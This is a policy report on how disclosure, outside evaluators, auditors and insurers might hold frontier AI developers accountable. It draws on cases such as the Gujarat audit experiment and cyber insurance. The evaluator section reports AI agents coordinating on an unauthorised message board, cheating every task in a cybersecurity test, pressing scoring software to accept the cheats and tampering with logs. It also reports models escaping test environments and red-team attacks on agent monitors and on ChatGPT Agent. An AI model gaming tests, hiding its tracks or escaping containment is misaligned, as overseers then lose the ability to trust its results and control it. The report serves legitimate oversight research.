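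| **Rating agencies' track records** | Partly | Few defaults among top ratings in normal years | Investors, but issuers choose the agency | Few | Partly | Accurate agencies reportedly gained nothing |

Some conditions matter more than others. Alternatives are essential only where the pressure comes from customers. People who live near a factory can rarely switch to another one, but the toxics inventory may still have reduced pollution because state governments used it. Gaming is a more serious problem than a lack of alternatives, because a scheme that can be gamed can do harm even if it meets the other four conditions, as the report cards did. A company also gains more from improving the number instead of the thing it measures when pressure from readers is stronger.

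### How frontier AI compares

**Comparable measure.** Los Angeles inspectors score every kitchen on the same scale, deducting five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. Frontier developers choose their own tests, thresholds and harnesses, so frontier AI fails this condition more clearly than any scheme in the table. If restaurants with a voluntary card really did improve almost as much as those with a compulsory one, a common format may deserve more attention from legislators than larger fines.

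The effect of disclosure on harm is hard to measure when the harm is rare. A county with about 20,000 restaurants had too few cases of serious food poisoning to settle whether grades prevented them. At the insurance example's risk of 0.5 percent per developer per year, five frontier developers would cause an average of 0.25 catastrophes in a decade, or 0.125 if disclosure halved the risk. The most likely number is zero either way, so nobody could tell from the record whether the law had worked.

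Researchers could instead count less serious incidents, such as agents escaping their test environments. These are more common, and a fall in their number would be encouraging. But they are related to catastrophes in roughly the way hygiene scores are related to outbreaks, and the Los Angeles dispute shows how hard it can be to infer fewer outbreaks from better scores.

**Readers with a stake.** This is the most favourable condition for frontier AI. A few dozen experts could read every framework and system card the leading developers publish, whereas the toxics inventory covered thousands of factories, most of which no reporter looked at. Attorneys general, evaluators and rival companies all have reasons to look for mistakes. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI shows that at least one small group is already doing so.

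Frontier developers also have well-known names and sell directly to consumers, like companies in the industries where Campa found newspaper coverage most effective. Investors may add less pressure. Hamilton's average loss of $4.1 million would be about 0.0005 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. Developers will probably care more about bad publicity driving away customers and employees or leading to stricter laws.

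The weakness is that most of these readers are outside volunteers or have other work to do, and few are paid to read a system card closely. If the small organisations that now compare the documents ran out of money, the effect could resemble that of a local newspaper closing.

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can choose another restaurant, but a company that dislikes a developer's safety results has only a handful of other suppliers, and they may have published nothing comparable. Someone who might die in an AI-assisted attack cannot protect themselves by choosing a different model. Like the factory's neighbours, they depend on the government to respond, and the evidence on refineries suggests that this can work.

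Developers can game these disclosures. They report on themselves, as factories do, and can favour easy cases, as hospitals did, by choosing tests that their models are likely to pass. Hospitals also used treatments that the report cards did not cover. Similarly, a developer worried about publishing bad results for a powerful model could delay its release and keep using it internally. The public would then see no transparency report, and only the state would receive a summary of the risks. The delay could make the public safer if the danger came from customers misusing the model, but not if it came from the model escaping the company's control.

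A legislature could partly avoid these problems by requiring disclosure of facts that meet more of the conditions than a capability score does. Examples include whether the developer ran every promised test before release and how many days outside evaluators had with the model. Both can be compared across companies, arise with every major release, and leave internal records that an auditor can check. A developer could still report good results on both while running weak tests, so the quality of the testing would still need to be judged separately.

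## Do evaluators and auditors have the capacity and independence?

Only specialists can judge whether a developer has tested its model properly, and few of them work outside the developers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that a handful of nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI safety. Attorneys general, insurers and licensing agencies would all need help from the same small group.

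### Who can do the work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI, its American counterpart, has far less. Among the nonprofits, METR had about 21 to 50 employees in January 2026 and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

Donors committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to its *Featured Research*. Its fundraising page, *METR*, says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

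Most evaluators specialise. Apollo looks mainly for deception, SecureBio for biological risks, and Irregular for security problems. Transluce studies what happens inside a model, and AVERI works on methods and standards for audits. A thorough audit of one developer would therefore need several evaluators. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

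Commercial auditors could add many more people. They already certify developers' ordinary computer security against established standards, but Brundage and colleagues consider methods for AI-specific problems, such as protecting model weights, much less developed. Freedman and Hadfield, who are more optimistic, think evaluators, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that the only thing missing is a system requiring them to use it. This is plausible for basic audits. Brundage and colleagues also expect that existing talent could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but say it could not meet demand if every developer wanted the highest.

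### What evaluators may see, and for how long

Developers decide how much access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
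|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1, black-box** | The evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| **AL2, grey-box** | The evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| **AL3, white-box** | The evaluator sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

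Most outside evaluators had only black-box access when Charnock and colleagues wrote, and some had very little time. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has improved since then. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought and test a "railfree" version as well as the final one. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. But METR still worked through an API and could not examine the model's internals.

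An evaluator with little time can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its task in one of every 2,000 runs on average, and the developer limits the evaluator to 200 runs a day. The evaluator has a 39 percent chance of seeing an attempt within five days (1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.39) and an 86 percent chance within twenty days.

Evaluators can rarely make full use of their time. Brundage and colleagues list tight usage limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and overloaded providers that switch to a weaker version of the model without saying so. A developer may also update the model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results.

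Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies could carry information from one to another. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can deal with most of these risks.

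### What outsiders found in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outsiders, two from METR and one from the research nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI first offered them two days, then invited them back twice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

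They learned things that evaluation scores would not have revealed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

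The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, July 7 to 13. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The record on secrecy is better, since the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise in the report.

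METR wants much more access for future investigations. According to The Decoder, it says investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

Even small teams can find weaknesses. In March 2026 METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

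An earlier government test illustrates why evaluators need time to follow up. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first analysis, it would have wrongly reported that attackers couldn't use the flaws.

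### When the evaluator's test causes harm

Outside evaluation can create its own risks. Anthropic's models made their three undetected break-ins during tests the company ran with Irregular. Freedman and Hadfield say a contractor had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet.

In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents similar to Anthropic's, in which two of its external testing partners had found models going beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. Because evaluators often test models with lowered safeguards, a faulty test environment can be more dangerous than the product on sale.

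A system of outside evaluation must also check the evaluators' security. Accreditation could require an evaluator to prove that its test environment is sealed before a developer hands over an unprotected model. If something goes wrong, someone who did not help run the test should investigate. METR was looking into the Anthropic incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

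### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Brundage and colleagues note a similar conflict in financial auditing, where Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost Arthur Andersen more than the audit fee.

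On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees much better terms, including company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

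METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the agreements to the accord it signed at the White House. The blogger thezvi details the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

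| Evaluator and host | Team and time | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Publishes without approval; Anthropic can request only narrow redactions |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Led by Faculty | Training, and how Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays; standards for access and reporting remain unsettled |
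| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Scope and resources agreed for each phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
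| **Transluce at OpenAI** | About six weeks, with eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Researchers who specialise in reading models' internals | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

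Four months inside a company is a big improvement on a few days of API access, but OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain employees. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is probably what an attorney general enforcing SB 53 would most want to know. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team.

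If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so they at least know that information is missing.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator often depends on employees to tell it where to look, and will learn less if they think talking to it could get them fired.

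The agreements also strain the evaluators' capacity. A six-person team would be 30 to 40 percent of Apollo's staff in January. If five developers each hosted six-person teams from three organisations, the teams would require 90 specialists, a large part of the few hundred who existed at the start of the year. These organisations would still have to test new models and investigate incidents.

### Dependence on access

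METR does not depend on developers for money, but it cannot do most of its work unless they give it access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships with companies affects its judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that this need influenced the design of the project, which included a "silent exit option" for participants. It also made METR slower to object to redactions and, in some cases, led it to refrain from making an unflattering claim. Readers can allow for the bias METR admits, but they cannot tell which claims it left out.

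A reviewer who sees confidential evidence may still leave some of the developer's choices unexamined. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems that automate research. The report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised publicly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to keep that evidence private.

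None of this proves that an evaluator has hidden a serious danger, and METR's findings on OpenAI's agents were unflattering. Measuring how much an auditor's dependence distorts its reports would take an experiment, and economists have run one on factory audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

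They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for the new rules. The other half continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
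3. A separate technical team returned to some of the factories, without warning the auditor, and repeated a random fifth of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures agreed with the repeat measurements.

The researchers also sent teams to repeat measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59 percent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

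Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each. This suggests that the false reports came from the incentives more than from dishonest or incompetent auditors.

The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This modest average effect came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases.

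The four changes were introduced together, so we cannot tell which mattered most. But the experiment provides much stronger evidence than a scandal does, because the factories under the new rules were chosen at random. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists describe a related experiment in which Gujarat roughly doubled its government inspections of some factories, with little effect on average emissions. The extra visits went to factories chosen at random, whereas the regulator's own inspectors had been good at picking out the worst offenders.

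### Credit ratings and financial audits

A change in who paid for credit ratings in the 1970s comes close to a comparable experiment. Moody's began to charge bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was largest for the bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

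In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. This supports Weil's fear that competing AI verifiers would become more lenient.

Financial auditing has strict rules on independence and an official inspection body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits and a badly supported opinion may still be correct.

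The inspections seem to help. Some countries used to refuse to let the board inspect their auditors, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. An "auditor of auditors" for AI might therefore improve audits even if it examined only a few.

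Brundage and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from financial audits, which have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud even though much of the public believes that a clean audit rules it out. An AI audit could create the same false confidence unless the auditor states clearly which kinds of deception the audit could have missed.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The Gujarat reform made the auditor's income independent of the factory's wishes. A nonprofit such as METR, which takes no fee, depends on developers for access instead. Paying it from a common fund would change little if a developer could still refuse it access the next time. A legal right of access on standard terms, which the American state laws lack, would do more to protect its independence. Pooled payment would matter more for commercial firms such as Accenture.

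A pool could cost developers little. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of auditors, but they do not recommend any particular way of paying, because there is so little evidence.

**Assignment** is harder with so few evaluators. Any qualified auditor in Gujarat could measure chimney emissions, so it mattered little which one was drawn. AI evaluators specialise, so a public body would have to draw separately for each kind of risk and might have only one or two qualified organisations to draw from. An evaluator would then keep working with the same few developers and would still have reason to stay on good terms with them.

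Repeat checks would have to cover a larger share of the work for AI evaluations than they did in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified ten readings and the technical team repeated a random fifth of all readings, the team had an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). An AI evaluator might make only one decisive judgement about a developer in a year, so the same rate would give a 20 percent chance of checking it. But a regulator with five developers to oversee could have a second team review every major conclusion.

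The second team would also need a fair way to decide whether the first had been wrong. A chimney's emissions have a true value that anyone with the right instrument can measure, but two honest AI evaluators can reach very different results, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might only learn to use the same conventional method. It would be safer to check whether the first team followed its stated method, reported all its results and explained its choices. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available so that the second team could repeat the work.

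Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because factories faced a numerical limit and a regulator with the power to close them. American frontier developers mostly set their own limits, and no state law lets officials stop a release because of an evaluator's finding. Under present laws, better incentives for auditors would probably make their reports more truthful but might not make developers much more careful.

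## Can insurers assess and influence frontier AI developers?

An insurer could charge a careless developer more without waiting for a regulator to act on an auditor's findings. But it would have to know enough to set the price, and the policy would have to be large enough to influence the developer. In 2026, many American insurers were preparing to cover less AI risk, and the specialist insurers that wanted to cover it sold mostly small policies to businesses that use AI.

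### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Insurers wrote most standard business policies before generative AI spread, so the policies neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them. The industry calls this *silent cover*. If a company's chatbot defames someone, its liability insurer may have to pay even though it never charged for that risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the work, sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if this figure worries people. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. But in research by the broker Gallagher, cited in Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally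 make some noise* (2026), one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording for American insurers. In July 2025 it published forms that let them exclude generative AI from business policies. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed its own exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under this wording a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint.

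CSIS, in a report sponsored by Fathom, writes that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, a figure from an April 23, 2026 article in The Information. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS also writes that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, but names no source. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, later counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, of which 2,369 were already in force, as Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

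These numbers overstate how far insurers have withdrawn. An insurer that files one form in every state can create dozens of records, and it may attach a form in force to a policy but doesn't have to. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one of the people who wrote the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. It also quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will prefer to charge extra for the risk.

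Insurance exclusions for AI losses do little to reward good safety practices. They give a business more reason to be careful, because it must bear those losses itself, but they apply no matter how careful it already is. They also affect frontier developers only indirectly, since businesses that use AI hold most of the policies.

### How much cover developers can buy

The leading developers struggle to find enough cover at any price. The Financial Times reported on October 8, 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. CSIS, which cites this report, gives no later figure and does not say what conditions the insurers attached. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported maximum, to settle a copyright case, and CSIS says the company is paying from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that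 arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough *capacity* for such companies, meaning capital that insurers are willing to put at risk.

A policy of this size gives an insurer little influence over a developer. In the earlier premium example, a developer with $300 million of cover saved only $1.2 million a year by installing safeguards that cost $20 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, the wholly owned insurers that Trout considers too dependent to restrain their parent companies.

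### Why AI is hard to insure

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The criteria include whether losses occur at random, how large a single loss could be, and whether insurers can charge an adequate premium.

CSIS gives two conflicting accounts of the result. In one, AI fails three criteria, raises doubts on five and passes one. In the other, it fails three and raises doubts on the other six. Both accounts list the maximum possible loss and information asymmetry as failures, and these two matter most for frontier developers. The accounts differ on whether the third failure is the size of the average loss or the frequency of losses.

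The maximum loss is a problem because many customers depend on the same few models. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the AI agents it examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent it will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use one model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that costs every one of them $1 million. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. It has to hold far more capital to cover that year, so it must charge higher premiums even though its average payout is the same.

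Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this concentration the only genuinely new obstacle they studied. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Most of the other obstacles, such as deliberate misconduct by the customer, already exist in other kinds of insurance.

Information asymmetry is a familiar problem for insurers. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, 144 participants in the London insurance market mostly gave "views and opinions rather than data", because insurers seldom ask customers how they use AI. Public sources are also incomplete. The *AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

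### What AI underwriters ask for

A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. It agrees with the customer on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and pays if the system does worse. Munich Re itself evaluated one such system, a mortgage-screening tool. Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about how the customer governs its use of AI, and will not provide cover without answers.

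AIUC requires customers to be certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, and has outside testers check them every quarter. The testers try to make an AI agent leak data, invent facts or take dangerous actions, and the price of cover depends on how safe the system proves to be, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC covers each customer for up to $50 million.

Armilla covers hallucinations, inaccuracies, poor performance and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million. It is a *managing general agent*, which means it writes policies on behalf of other insurers, here two at Lloyd's of London. Those insurers put up the capital but rely on Armilla's judgement of the risk. This weakens Weil's argument that insurers judge carefully because they stake their own money, unless Armilla also loses income when claims are high.

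There is no clear public evidence that any of these companies uses a developer's published evaluations to set a price or decide on cover. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggests one reason. A test of the underlying model cannot show whether a business has properly controlled the system it built around that model. For example, if a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, an underwriter wants to know which payment tools the agent can reach, whether there is a spending limit, and whether anyone has tried to get round it, but cannot learn this from the developer's system card.

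Evaluations of the model itself would be much more relevant to a policy for the developer. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores in place of missing claims data, much as cyber insurers can use the results of hired hackers' attempts to break into a customer's network. This is still a proposal, and its usefulness would depend on the quality of the tests.

Insurers' responses to a 2026 disclosure show how hard such results are to interpret. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and offered it only to vetted partners. An executive at the cyber insurer Cowbell said nobody could defend against attacks on the scale it made possible. According to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026), the chief executive of Everest, another insurer, thought the media had exaggerated the danger and said the industry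 was in the same "arms race" as before AI. So two insurers could learn of the same capability and want to charge very different premiums.

Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that insurers need independent evaluations of such models. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, he says that without them insurers may charge extra for uncertainty, which raises costs for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, as Global Reinsurance notes, but insurers could not choose the tests. Tests of how well a model attacks networks may not measure what an insurer most needs to know, such as how many of its customers one attack could reach.

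### The discouraging record of cyber insurance

Many insurers expect AI cover to develop as cyber insurance did, with exclusions first and specialist policies later. Daniel Schwarcz, the legal scholar who made the case for full disclosure in insurance, and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that this would be bad for safety. They find that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks, for several connected reasons.

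**Missing data.** For years American companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but few other cyber incidents, and most kept those other incidents quiet to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Early cyber insurance policies therefore covered mainly data breaches. When insurers began to cover other incidents, past claims were a poor guide to future losses because attackers changed their tactics. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not foreseen the surge, and they then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

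Insurers' assessments of a company's security are usually shallow and based on a long questionnaire. Many questionnaires ask whether the company uses *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. A company that protects staff email this way but leaves its administrators' accounts exposed might still answer yes. Insurers would learn more from closer inspection, but customers dislike it and can switch to a less demanding insurer.

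Because insurers can't measure the risk well, they base most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry. A company that improves its security pays about the same as before, so the premium gives it little reason to improve.

Insurers also lack good evidence about which precautions work. Their claims files often do not record what protection a customer had when it was attacked, partly because, according to Trout, lawyers avoid creating written evidence that could help someone sue the customer. Without those records, the insurer cannot learn from the attack how to protect its other customers.

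A flaw in Windows or a large cloud service could affect thousands of customers at once. Insurers responded by limiting how much cyber risk they took on and keeping deductibles high.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to recur with AI, and some to be worse. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, and there is even less agreement about which safeguards work. They conclude that insurers are likely to help AI companies limit their legal liability without making the systems much safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count.

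*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz, argues more broadly that scholars and policymakers expect too much from insurers as private regulators. An insurer can profit from covering a dangerous activity without making it safer, if it charges enough. According to CSIS, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims. The two positions are compatible, because insurers may learn to cover AI losses profitably without doing much to prevent them.

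### Why reporting should come first

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, so they praise California for choosing transparency over liability in SB 53. They think regulators wasted twenty years by assuming that cyber insurers would collect the data themselves. Trout and colleagues, who have far more faith in insurers, also want to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents.

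In its present form, SB 53 will give insurers little of this data, because the public will see only anonymous totals. These totals could help an insurer estimate how often incidents occur across the industry, but not decide which developer deserves a lower premium. A legislature could let approved insurers see the individual reports under a duty of confidentiality, as bank regulators see accounts that the public cannot.

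A legal duty to report can also take years to produce any information. Schwarcz and Wolff expected the federal law on cyber incidents to take effect in 2026, but Khan found that officials that year still hadn't decided what companies must report.

### Better results in cyber, medicine and nuclear power

Cyber insurers did improve. Trout and colleagues report that insurers came to agree on minimum precautions, including multi-factor authentication, and in 2021 several large insurers set up a company called CyberAcuView to analyse their combined data. But insurers spread multi-factor authentication only after they had paid for many attacks, too late to lessen the surge in ransomware. Nobody has shown how much the requirement reduced losses, and Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about questionnaires apply to it too. Even if the requirement worked, an insurer that learns from a wave of claims would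 learn too late to prevent a first catastrophe.

Medicine offers a better precedent for ordinary losses. In the 1970s, American anaesthetists faced rising malpractice insurance premiums. Their professional society and the insurers began studying confidential claims together and using the lessons to make procedures safer. Doctors who adopted these procedures paid 15 to 25 percent less in premiums. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit the project with much of this, although equipment and training also improved. The project worked where cyber insurance struggled because the insurers shared what they knew and could link precautions to results.

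Nuclear power is the main example of insurers pricing catastrophic risk. In the 1970s, insurers had hardly any accidents to learn from, and estimated that a serious one would occur about once every 400 *reactor-years* (years of operation by a single reactor). A government report of the time estimated one every 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between one accident every 4 years and one every 200. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This is good evidence, though from only one case, that people with money at stake can price a new danger without a long record of claims.

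The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed nuclear operators how large their own uninsured losses could be. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants with help from other operators' staff and pools information about incidents, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Energy Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums to plants with good safety records. Serious incidents fell sharply afterwards, but the federal regulator had also tightened its rules, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to insurance.

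### Which precedent fits frontier AI

How well insurers can assess and influence frontier AI developers depends on the kind of loss. Faulty advice, leaked data and mistaken payments will produce many claims, whereas catastrophic risks may produce no claims for decades and then losses larger than any insurer can pay.

| | Cyber | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | Routine AI losses | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
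| **Enough claims to learn from** | Yes, but attackers change tactics | Yes | No | Yes, but models change within months | No |
| **Shared incident data** | Little before 2021 | Yes | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Little so far | Mostly confidential reports to governments |
| **Can one fault affect many customers?** | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
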